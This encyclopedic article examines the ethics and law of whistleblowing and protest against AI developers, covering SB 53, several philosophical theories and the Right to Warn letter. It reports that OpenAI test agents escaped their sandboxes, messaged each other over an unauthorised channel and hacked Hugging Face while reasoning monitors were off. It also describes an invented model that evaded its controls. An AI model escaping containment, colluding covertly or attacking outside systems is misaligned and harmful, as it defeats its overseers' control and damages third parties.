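# Whistleblowing, Protest and Defensive Action Against AI Developers

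## Kinds of misconduct, kinds of intervention, and what it means to justify one

People use whistleblowing, protest and defensive action against AI developers to expose, slow or stop an organisation they believe is building artificial intelligence illegally or dangerously. They may be current or former employees, campaigners or strangers, and their actions range from a note to a manager to a physical attack. Most of the organisations are companies, a handful of which train the most capable models, though governments also build AI or pay others to build it. Whether an act is defensible depends on what the developer has done, how good the evidence is, and how the act would affect other people. An act may also be defensible morally but not legally, or legally but not morally.

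### What unsafe conduct can look like

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into another firm's servers. (An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step.) Four nonprofit groups opened a lawsuit against five AI companies that November with an account of the episode. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that hundreds of agents escaped onto the open internet and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later.

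OpenAI agrees with the complaint on the main facts, which matters because a complaint gives only one side's account. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack, and ran them in sandboxes, meaning sealed-off virtual computers. The agents got around the isolation and exchanged messages over an unauthorised channel. Between about 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and some private data. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July. Staff traced the intrusion to their own test the next day, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted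 1,200 agents that had used the message channel and 700 that went on to join the attack. These figures and dates support the complaint's "hundreds" and "days later".

The agents did the damage, but the conduct that anyone could report or protest against was that of people at OpenAI. They ran the tests without the safeguards the company puts on its public products because they wanted to learn what the models could do and decide what protection a release would need. Other choices are harder to defend. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident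 on 5 July did not understand what that meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the incident, and OpenAI says that its customers' data was unaffected. The conduct was unsafe because it exposed outsiders to a risk that OpenAI did not have under control. How far the company was at fault is less clear. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the outside investigators had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company investigated and repaired the failure.

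### Unlawful conduct and lawful danger

An event like this may not break any rule about AI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers (those who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations) to report certain safety incidents, but a state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law mostly counts incidents that kill, injure or cause very large losses, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it exempts the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

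Conduct that one statute does not cover may still violate another. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the grounds as unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The suit also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. OpenAI responded that the attorney general was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI has itself put the danger in the July case on record, but whether its conduct was illegal is still in dispute, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

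One reason the two differ is that the law often depends on who acted and with what intent. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose. Chaudhry thought it would probably be a crime under the federal computer-fraud statute and might lead to an indictment or sanctions. The theft of credentials would have affected Hugging Face in much the same way.

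Conduct can also be unlawful without being dangerous. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer that materially changes its published safety framework to post the new version within 30 days. Posting it a day late would break the law without endangering anyone. Fortune (2026) reported a more serious allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which in February 2026 accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework called for. The allegation is unproven, but SB 53 requires large developers to keep to their frameworks, so if it is true, the release was illegal whether or not the model ever hurts anyone.

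Whether conduct is illegal matters in practice to someone thinking of intervening, because some official usually has the power to act against illegal conduct. If the conduct is dangerous but legal, there may be no one to report it to. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, notes that the state attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when no law has been broken.

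Legality also matters morally. A legislature that leaves an activity legal has, at least in principle, decided that the public will bear its risks, and a private person who stops that activity overrules the decision. People disagree about how much this should count. It counts for less if the legislature never considered the danger or misjudged it. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state to toughen SB 53 after its own agents had slipped past it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

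### Proven and suspected danger

In late May an OpenAI team had a few odd observations, and by 20 July the company had proof. Most decisions about whether to intervene are made with evidence somewhere between those two levels, and the harm can happen before there is proof. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the same problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may lock in bad policy and rules made too late may leave people exposed. Governments can commission more research, but an employee who finds a worrying file may have no way to get more evidence.

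"Suspected" covers two kinds of doubt. A person can be unsure of the facts, such as whether a test failed, or can know that it failed but not whether the fault will ever hurt anyone. Investigation can settle the first kind of doubt but often not the second, because the outcome depends on chance and new technology lacks the long record needed to estimate the odds.

The law has its own standards of belief. According to LawAI, an employee who works on serious risks needs only a "good faith" belief, meaning an honest one, to use the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide. To be protected against retaliation (a penalty for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit), the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe", meaning grounds that would persuade a sensible person. Neither standard requires proof, or that the belief turn out to be true.

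### The engineer and the false assessment

An invented case helps keep these distinctions apart. An engineer works for a company that is about to release a powerful model. The company's safety assessment falsely states that the model never tried to get around its controls during testing. While looking for something else, the engineer finds records of test runs in which it did, and sees that somebody left them out of the assessment. The engineer does not know who left them out or why, or whether the model would do any harm once released.

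In variant A, the law required the assessment because the company is a large developer under SB 53. Such developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The law forbids materially false statements about that risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake might not be an offence. Developers may also redact trade secrets or security details if they describe and justify the redactions. A redaction therefore doesn't prove concealment, and runs that somebody quietly dropped from the results are much better evidence of it.

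In variant B, the company breaks no law. It is too small for SB 53 to apply, and the assessment is an internal paper that managers use to decide on the release. They never publish it or show it to customers or investors, so no outsider is deceived. The model, the missing runs and the danger to the public are the same as in variant A.

In variant C, the company runs a classified project for a government. Showing the records to an outsider may be a crime, and the officials with the power to stop the work may be the ones who ordered it. SB 53 might not help, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

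### From a quiet report to force

The table lists what the engineer, or somebody outside the company, might do. It runs roughly from the mildest act to the gravest.

| Intervention | Who can do it | Whose rights it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Insiders | Colleagues whom it accuses (reputation, a fair hearing) |
| Report to an authority | Insiders; outsiders can also complain or sue | The developer (confidentiality); the people accused |
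| Leak | Insiders, including contractors with access | The developer (trade secrets, contract); anyone whose private data is in the documents |
| Refusal to work | Insiders; suppliers can refuse too | The developer, as far as a contract binds the person refusing |
| Protest | Anyone | Neighbours and passers-by, usually slightly |
| Blockade | Anyone | Staff and visitors (free movement); the owner (use of its premises) |
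| Sabotage | Insiders or outsiders | The owner (property); customers who rely on the systems; bystanders whom the damage endangers |
| Force against persons | Insiders or outsiders | The people attacked and those near them (life and bodily safety) |

Whistleblowing is disclosure by a present or former insider of an organisation's wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. The first two rows are its usual forms. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure to the press or public, and only some leaks are whistleblowing. Giving a reporter the missing test runs would qualify, but giving them the launch date would not. Sabotage is deliberately damaging or disabling property or systems to stop an activity. A blockade stops the activity temporarily and leaves property and systems intact.

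The table's order is only rough. A lawful march imposes less on others than a leak of trade secrets does, though it is two rows lower. Refusing to work imposes even less, and it has already happened. Mission Local reported that a researcher at Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, had quit publicly over the risks of AI. The table also doesn't measure the consequences for the person who acts, which can range from an afternoon spent on a march to a career ended by an internal report.

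A person's position matters as much as severity. The engineer has the records and can show them to someone, while an outsider usually has to rely on what others disclose. In July, the public learned of the intrusion only because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to announce it. Outsiders can take the most serious actions on the list, though they may know the least about what is happening inside the developer.

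An action can affect someone's rights without wronging them. In variant A, the company has a general claim to its employees' confidentiality, but that claim hardly extends to hiding a breach of the law from the state. The engineer can't make this argument in variant B, and would have to argue instead that the danger outweighs the company's claim.

### Lawful, justified and excused

An act is legally justified if the law permits it, either outright or because a court accepts a defence. It is morally justified if it is right, or at least permissible, all things considered. The engineer's case shows that an act can be justified in one sense but not the other. If the missing runs in variant C point to a grave danger and every official channel has failed, leaking them might be the right thing to do even if the engineer goes to prison for it. In variant B, the engineer could lawfully resign and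 tell nobody about the records, but that silence may be wrong if nobody else knows of the danger.

Justifying an act means defending the act itself, while excusing it means granting that the act was wrong but denying that the person deserves blame, or full blame, for it. Duress and mistakes that anyone might have made are standard excuses. For example, an outsider might damage a developer's equipment because an expert forgery has falsely convinced him that the machines are about to cause a disaster. Perhaps nobody should blame him much, but the owner did nothing to deserve the loss. The distinction affects how other people may respond. If an act is justified, others may generally help with it, and guards who know the facts have reason to stand aside. If it is only excusable, others may stop it, anyone who knows better would be wrong to help, and the owner has a fair claim to compensation.

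Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can justify an act or only excuse it. Some hold that justification depends on the facts, so the deceived outsider had only an excuse. Others hold that an act is justified if the evidence available at the time supported it, even if that evidence was misleading. Suppose the engineer's missing runs came from a broken test, and a colleague was right to drop them. The engineer's report to a manager was then an excusable error on the first view and justified on the second. The difference matters little in this case, because somebody checks the records, explains about the broken test, and the matter ends there. If the engineer had wrecked the company's servers on the same evidence, the explanation would come too late to help the owner or the customers who depended on them.

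## When an insider may report or go public, and when there is a duty to

An internal report needs little justification, because a manager can check it and hardly anyone outside the company will hear of it if it is mistaken. Philosophers have argued mostly about what an insider may do after reporting internally. In the encyclopedia entry *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) compares reports inside the organisation, reports to a supervisory authority and disclosure through the media, and finds that going public raises the most ethical questions. These include whether going public is permissible, since it seems to wrong the employer, and whether it is a duty. It may be permissible without being a duty, because employers often punish people who speak out.

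### De George and the prevention of harm

Richard De George, an American business ethicist, gave the answer that most later writers start from. He had in mind engineers at large manufacturers, and in particular the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. An employee may go public about the safety of a product if:

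1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
2. the employee has told his or her superiors about it;
3. the superiors have not dealt with it, and the employee has gone through every other channel in the company, up to the board of directors.

For a duty to go public, De George adds two conditions:

4. the employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the employee is right and the company's policy is wrong;
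5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* defines the harm condition more broadly, to include harm from a firm's policies as well as its products, and harm to its employees as well as the public. This version would cover a decision to release a model without proper tests.

The conditions rest on a general duty to prevent serious harm to other people. Going public usually damages the employer, so the harm to be prevented has to be serious and the employee has to try gentler means first. It often damages the employee too, so requiring it would be a lot to ask of someone who has only a hunch, or when it would achieve nothing.

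In variant A, the engineer's company has published a false summary of a safety assessment that the law requires. Suppose the engineer has told a manager, then the head of safety, then the board, and none of them has acted. The missing test runs prove that the assessment is false, but not that the model will hurt anyone, and De George's permission concerns harm that a product "will" do. On a strict reading, then, his conditions don't give the engineer permission to go public. They don't forbid it either, because De George wrote that employees may go public if the conditions hold, not "only if" they hold. On a looser reading, which treats a serious risk as a kind of serious harm, the engineer may go public.

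The same goes for permission in variant B, where the company breaks no law and the false assessment is an internal paper, because the danger and the evidence are the same. But speaking out is less likely to work. In variant A the state attorney general can act against a false statement, while in variant B no official has a clear power to step in, and publicity would have to work by embarrassing the company or worrying its customers. Because De George's conditions tie the duty to what a disclosure can achieve, they have the uncomfortable result of making a duty less likely in the case where the public has less protection.

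Even in variant A, insiders have doubted that officials would do much. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, cite a survey of employees at frontier AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which ran the survey, and the article does not give the number of respondents. The survey also predates California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and that lawsuit gives insiders somewhat more reason to expect a response. Even so, few people could honestly claim "strong evidence" that a disclosure would prevent a disaster.

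### Evidence of a harm that has not happened

The demand for documents makes more sense for a car than for an AI model. A manufacturer can crash a number of cars and count the fires, and an engineer can copy the results. No comparable record exists for a kind of accident that has never happened, involving a model that is a few weeks old. An engineer who has to wait for documents that would convince everyone of the danger may not get them until after an accident.

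An insider who waits for proof of serious harm may report too late to prevent it. If a member of the OpenAI team that noticed the first warning signs in May had waited for such proof, they would have stayed silent until a week after the July break-in ended.

One possible fix is to count expected harm instead of certain harm. Let p be the chance of a disaster if the engineer stays silent, q the chance if the engineer speaks out, and H the number of people it would kill. Speaking out then saves (p − q) × H lives on average. This lets a small chance of a very large disaster count as serious, which seems right. But nobody knows p. Suppose H is fifty, close to the threshold for catastrophic risk in SB 53, and speaking out would remove the danger completely. If p is 1 in 100, the disclosure saves half a life on average. If p is 1 in 100,000, it saves one two-thousandth of a life. Competent people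 could disagree by that much about a new model, so one might conclude that the engineer has a duty to speak out and another that doing so would be an overreaction.

Requiring documents about what the company did works better. The engineer can't document a future disaster, but can document that the model tried to get around its controls, that the assessment contains the opposite claim, and that somebody left out the relevant runs. An impartial observer can check all of this without holding any view about the future of AI. There should still be some plausible way for the concealed fact to matter, since otherwise falsifying an unrelated budget would qualify, but the engineer would no longer have to prove that the harm is coming.

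This changes De George's theory quite a lot, because the case for going public now depends mainly on the company's concealment. The possible harm is a reason to take that concealment seriously.

### Davis and complicity

Michael Davis, an American philosopher of professional ethics, had argued for a similar change in 1996, for reasons unrelated to AI. He thought theories like De George's don't fit what whistleblowers actually do, and he gave three examples.

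The first problem, burden, is that an ordinary duty to help strangers covers only help that requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often lose their careers. A duty to blow the whistle therefore can't be a duty of that kind. Davis called another problem "missing harm": many well-known whistleblowers exposed a wrong that was not about to injure anyone. He also pointed out that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn of. If a duty to blow the whistle requires strong evidence that it will succeed, hardly any of them had that duty.

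Davis tested his argument on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and later testified to the presidential commission that investigated its destruction. His testimony came too late to save the seven astronauts, but it could still help prevent a false official record. Davis argued that if a false record counts as a harm, "harm" means little more than "wrong". One can answer that an honest account of the accident makes the next flight safer, so Boisjoly was preventing harm. That answer works for Challenger, but it is harder to extend to other cases, such as exposing a fraud that has already ended. Defenders of De George have said more generally that Davis misreads both the theory and the cases.

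In place of harm Davis put complicity, which means sharing in a wrong that others commit. On his theory an employee must reveal what he or she knows, to the public or to someone who suitably represents it, when:

- the information comes from the employee's work for the organisation;
- the employee belongs to the organisation voluntarily;
- the employee believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
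- the employee believes that his or her work will contribute to that wrong unless he or she reveals it publicly;
- the employee has good grounds for both beliefs;
- both beliefs are true.

Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes the idea behind this, that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". People accept that they may have to make large sacrifices to stop taking part in a wrong, even if they would not have to make the same sacrifices to rescue a stranger. A duty to blow the whistle can therefore hold despite the burden on the employee. It can also hold when there is no harm, since a wrong is enough, and when the company carries on as before, since an employee who speaks out has stopped being complicit.

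Variant A fits the theory well. The company is telling the public something false about a danger, which is a serious wrong even if no accident follows. If the engineer works on the model, they are helping to bring about a release that rests on a false statement. The engineer probably has a duty to speak out, and the state attorney general would be a suitable person to tell.

In variant B it is less clear that the company is doing wrong. If a subordinate dropped the runs to meet a deadline, the managers are unknowingly relying on a false paper, and it would be odd to accuse the company of a wrong committed against it. An internal report would settle the matter. If managers see the missing runs and release the model without investigating, they are knowingly exposing the public to danger, and anyone who goes on building the model is contributing. Davis's conditions don't require trying internal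 channels first, but in this case the engineer can't tell whether the conditions are met without reporting internally.

The theory works less well for people who are not involved in the wrongdoing. An accountant at the company who came across the same records would have contributed almost nothing to the model, and would therefore have almost no duty of this kind, even if many lives depended on the information. De George's theory handles this case better. Davis's theory also has difficulty with resignation. An engineer who quits stops contributing and could claim to be no longer complicit, though the public would be no safer. Davis could reply that the engineer's code remains in the model. But as CIO Wiki, a reference site for technology managers, points out, his account allows only current insiders to blow the whistle. The idea of complicity doesn't seem to require this restriction, and a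 former employee may still be one of the few people who have the information.

### Ceva and Bocchiola and the duty to answer for one's role

De George and Davis both picture an individual who breaks with the organisation. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) distinguish "extrema ratio" views, which treat whistleblowing as a last resort for an individual acting on conscience, from "deontic" views, which treat reporting wrongdoing as an ordinary duty that comes with a job. They hold a deontic view, and argue in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of an organisation's practice of accountability. An individual act of dissent, on their account, may deserve praise but is not a duty.

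Jing argues in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that an organisation is a system of interdependent roles governed by rules, and that it can function only if people perform their roles properly. When one person doesn't, the damage extends beyond those directly harmed, because everyone else relies on that person's work. Members therefore owe one another an account of how they use their positions, and someone who notices a misuse has a duty to ask for that account by blowing the whistle. Bocchiola and Ceva's *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* argues that an institution's own members are mainly responsible for overseeing it.

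This gives the most satisfying answer about variant B. The managers are using the assessment to decide whether to release the model, and someone has given them a false one. The engineer can see that whoever dropped the runs should explain why, without relying on a law or a theory about the end of the world. The same duty exists in variant A, and it holds even if the model turns out to be harmless. The accountant has it too, as a member of the organisation, though perhaps less strongly.

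The engineer's duty to people outside the company is a separate question. Ceva and Bocchiola developed their account mainly for public institutions, whose officials hold power on behalf of citizens. A private company is accountable to its owners, and to others only as far as the law or its own promises require. In variant A, the law makes the company accountable to the public for its catastrophic risks, so when the company fails to correct itself, the engineer's duty plausibly extends to telling the state. In variant B, it is hard to derive a duty to tell a newspaper from a duty among colleagues without a further premise, such as that a company that exposes the public to grave danger owes the public an explanation even if no law requires one. Many people would accept that premise, but it again relies on harm to justify the duty.

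Jing objects that the account is too idealistic because it depends on an organisation that is already transparent and works well, with wrongdoing limited to isolated events. If the board ordered the omission, an engineer who reports it internally gives the evidence to the people who want to hide it. Ceva and Bocchiola could answer that the duty to demand an account survives even if the channel for it doesn't work, but the engineer would then again have to decide alone.

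Other critics worry that whistleblowing would become routine. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* disputes a related account by Ceva and Ferretti and argues that disclosure should remain a last resort, partly because people in a hierarchy differ in how involved they are and how much they can do. Another worry is that colleagues with a duty to report one another will stop trusting each other. This worry is much stronger for disclosures to outsiders than for questions inside a team, where engineers already review one another's code every day and don't see it as disloyal.

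### Loyalty, promises, personal cost and error

All three theories leave room for the objection that a loyal employee keeps quiet. Some scholars think whistleblowing is disloyal by definition, while others doubt it (Oxford University Press), and much depends on what loyalty means. If it means obeying managers, the engineer is disloyal as soon as they bypass a manager to report. If it means caring about the company's purpose, the engineer in variant B who tells managers about a false assessment is helping them. Loyalty to colleagues is harder to dismiss. It gives the engineer a reason to ask the people who wrote the assessment about the missing runs before accusing them, but not to help them hide the answer from the public.

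The engineer has also promised to keep the company's secrets in return for a salary. The usual reply is that two parties can't make a binding agreement to conceal a wrong against a third. This is convincing where the secret is the wrong itself, as in variant A, but it doesn't release the engineer from the rest of the promise. Leaks could also make everyone less safe. The missing runs exist because somebody tested the model and wrote down the results, and a company that expects leaks may keep fewer test records or show them to fewer people. This is a reason to prefer recipients who can keep a confidence, and to disclose no more than necessary.

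Whistleblowers often suffer severe harm. *Whistle-blowing and morality* (Bouville, 2007) reports interviews by Rothschild and Miethe in which two thirds of whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire early, 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety, and more than half had family problems. These figures probably exaggerate the danger of an ordinary report, because an employee whose manager listens and fixes the fault is unlikely to appear in a study of whistleblowers. Alford, whom Bouville also cites, even defines whistleblowers by the retaliation they suffer, and calls someone who reports a fault and suffers none simply a responsible employee.

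Bouville argues that there is no duty to blow the whistle because it requires too great a sacrifice. Most people could save more lives than a typical whistleblower does by selling everything they own and giving the money to the starving. Almost nobody does this, so people who demand that an engineer give up a career are imposing a rule they don't follow themselves. But a demand can be right even if the person making it is a hypocrite. The comparison also overlooks Davis's point, because the engineer may be helping to build the model, while most people have not helped to cause the starvation.

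Bouville adds that whistleblowing can't be both compulsory and heroic, since a hero does more than duty requires. But people call a firefighter who goes into a burning house a hero, even if the job demands it. The more persuasive conclusion is that what insiders stand to lose affects whether they have a duty to report or go public, but hardly affects whether they may. An engineer with a sick child and no savings may have no duty to go to the press, but would do nothing wrong by going. The losses insiders face also give other people duties. Ganz and Koch argue that the ability to report a catastrophic risk should not depend on charity or on individuals' willingness to lose their livelihoods.

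Finally, the engineer may be wrong. The runs might come from a broken test, belong to an early version of the model that nobody intends to release, or appear in a document the engineer has not seen. A false alarm can ruin a colleague's reputation, and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Silence can also be a mistake, and it is harder to correct because nobody else knows there is anything to check. It is sensible to match the evidence to the audience. A suspicion is enough to raise a question with a colleague, but a report to the board needs the records, and a newspaper story needs records that someone independent has examined.

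Davis's theory is not much help here because it makes the duty depend on the engineer's beliefs being true. Under this theory, an engineer who had good grounds but was mistaken had no duty, though nobody could have known that beforehand. Some writers hold that a whistleblower acts rightly only if their motives are pure. Bouville replies that he should still thank someone who saves his life out of greed or revenge. A grudge is a reason to check the engineer's evidence more carefully, but it matters very little once the evidence has held up.

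### What a leak needs beyond an internal report

An engineer can withdraw an internal complaint, and an official can keep a report confidential, but nobody can take back a document once the press has published it. To be justified, a leak to the press therefore has to meet some conditions that an internal report does not.

Internal channels must have failed, or the engineer must have good reason to think they would. De George would have the employee go all the way up to the board. That is reasonable if there is time and the board is honest. It would be pointless if the directors had ordered the omission, and it could do harm if they would respond by deleting the records. A release planned for the next morning might leave no time. A mere feeling that nobody ever listens should not count. The engineer ought to be able to name the person who would block the report, or the date by which it would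 be too late.

An insider should normally go to an outside authority, if there is one, before going to a reporter. In variant A this means the state attorney general, who can investigate without publishing anything. In variant B there may be no such official, so an engineer there could run out of alternatives sooner. A leak may therefore be easier to justify in variant B, where the company has broken no law, than in variant A, where it has.

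The leak should also contain only what is needed to show the wrongdoing. The political philosopher Delmas argues that government leaks are presumptively wrong but can be justified when they concern something of public importance and the leaker keeps within suitable limits. The same approach works for companies. To show that the assessment is false, the engineer needs the relevant passage and enough of the records to prove that the runs took place and what they found. The company's unreleased products, its prices and the rest of the engineer's hard drive are irrelevant. A person who copies everything and leaves others to look for wrongdoing has not yet identified a wrong that would justify the copying.

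Third parties need protection as well. Test records can contain personal data, and they usually contain the names of junior staff. The engineer doesn't know who dropped the runs, so publishing the names of everyone on the team would expose several innocent people to the anger of strangers. A careful reporter can remove names, ask an independent expert about the records and put the allegation to the company before publishing it, whereas posting the files online skips these steps. The company may have a good explanation that the engineer never heard.

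### Material that is dangerous in itself

Some of the information an insider holds is evidence of misconduct, and some could endanger people if released. The false assessment is only evidence. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a working copy of the model, are the second kind, because anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model and can try to remove its safeguards. If the engineer's complaint is that the company can't control the model, publishing the weights would give it to people who may not try to control it at all.

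The weights would also prove little, because they do not show who left the runs out of the assessment, or that anyone did. An employee who believes a model is dangerous cannot justify releasing it with the general argument that open models let outsiders study them, because that argument is about how companies should release models. The only real argument from whistleblowing is that independent experts may need the model to confirm what the engineer describes. They could do this through supervised access, which an authority can demand or a company can grant, without anyone publishing the weights.

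Technical details are more difficult because they can be both evidence and a hazard. Suppose the missing runs show that the model gave a tester usable instructions for making a pathogen. The transcript would be the best proof, but publishing it would give everyone the instructions. A similar problem arises in variant A if the records show exactly how the model got around its controls, since other people might use the same method. De George's demand for convincing documents then favours disclosure, but the aim of preventing harm is a reason against it.

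An insider can resolve this by disclosing different things to different people. The public can learn that the model failed a test, how serious the failure was and that the company hid it. The transcript can go to someone with the expertise to judge it and the means to keep it safe. This works only if such a person exists. Ganz and Koch point out that when a whistleblower reports that a model could help to create bioweapons, the office that receives the report must be able to understand and test the claim. If no office can, a responsible insider has to choose between a vague warning that the company can deny and a detailed one that could do damage. The vague warning is then almost always the better choice, because the insider can add details later but can't take them back once they are disclosed.

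Companies could abuse this reasoning by calling every embarrassing document hazardous. To guard against this, anyone who withholds material, whether a company or an insider, should state what kind of material is missing and why, as SB 53 requires for redactions.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Insiders at AI companies made their own proposal in an open letter on 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen current or former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signers stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked there. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

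The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share what they know. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone outside the company. The signers added that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, which is also the situation of the engineer in variant B.

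The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits, such as shares that an employee has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
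3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle comes close to De George's view that internal channels come first. The signers accepted that employees should begin with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then. A company must therefore build a channel that works before it can expect to hear concerns first. The principles are also broader than Davis's theory in that they cover former employees, who made up eight of the thirteen signers.

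The letter says less about hazardous material. It asks employees to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and to respect trade secrets, but a recipe for a pathogen may not be a trade secret. A company could reasonably accept the fourth principle and add an exception for model weights and dangerous technical details.

Some companies have adopted measures like those in the proposal. In May 2024, before the letter appeared, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticise the company and told them that it would not cancel their vested shares. In October 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. SB 53 has since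 made the internal part of the second principle a legal requirement for large developers. None of these steps goes as far as the fourth principle, under which employees could disclose confidential information about a risk to the public after everything else had failed, and keep their jobs.

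## What the law protects when AI workers report

A company can rewrite its own policy on raising concerns, and courts may not enforce the old version for an employee who trusted it. Statutes give firmer protection, but they vary widely by place. The engineer who found the missing test runs could have a good claim in London and none in San Francisco for the same report. California matters most in practice because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) all have staff there and because the state has a whistleblower law written specifically for AI.

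### Two California laws and the people they cover

California had a general whistleblower law long before SB 53. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code forbids employers in every industry from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, either to a government agency or to someone inside the company who can investigate. The section does not cover reports of danger alone, so it does not protect an employee who reports a reckless but lawful test. LawAI contrasts this with New York's general law, which also covers contractors and reports of a serious danger to public health.

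SB 53 fills part of that gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Vensure's *California enacts new safety and disclose requirements for AI systems*. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires employers to notify only "covered employees" of their rights, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) can give a different impression of whom the law protects, because it tells employers to notify "all employees".

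Section 1107.1(a) of the statute forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. Section 1107.1(j) preserves the older section 1102.5, expressly including the right of employees who are not covered to report breaches of SB 53. Any employee may therefore report that the company has broken the law, but only covered employees are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

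It is unclear how many people are covered. A critical safety incident can be the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or loss of property, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It can also be a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights, so a broad reading would cover a large share of a laboratory's staff. A narrow reading would cover only the few people who work on catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide between the two. The narrow reading would exclude an engineer who helps to build the model and came across the missing runs by accident. Both readings would probably exclude the accountant who saw the same records.

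### What the employee must believe

A covered employee who reports a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must contribute to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

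These limits exclude some alarming cases. On LawAI's reading, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to qualify, and a risk of hundreds of deaths may not qualify either if they would happen separately. A cyberattack that a person tells the model to carry out does not qualify, however large it is. It is also hard to know when someone has reasonable cause to believe in a risk that nobody can measure. The engineer's records show a model getting around its controls, which fits the third route, but they do not show that fifty people could die as a result.

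Before the OpenAI break-in of July 2026, an employee who had told a manager in May that agents were reaching the internet would have struggled to connect that with mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. An employee who reported in July that the agents were breaking into another company's servers would have been in a better position, because that looks like a computer crime, and section 1102.5 protects reports of any suspected breach of state or federal law.

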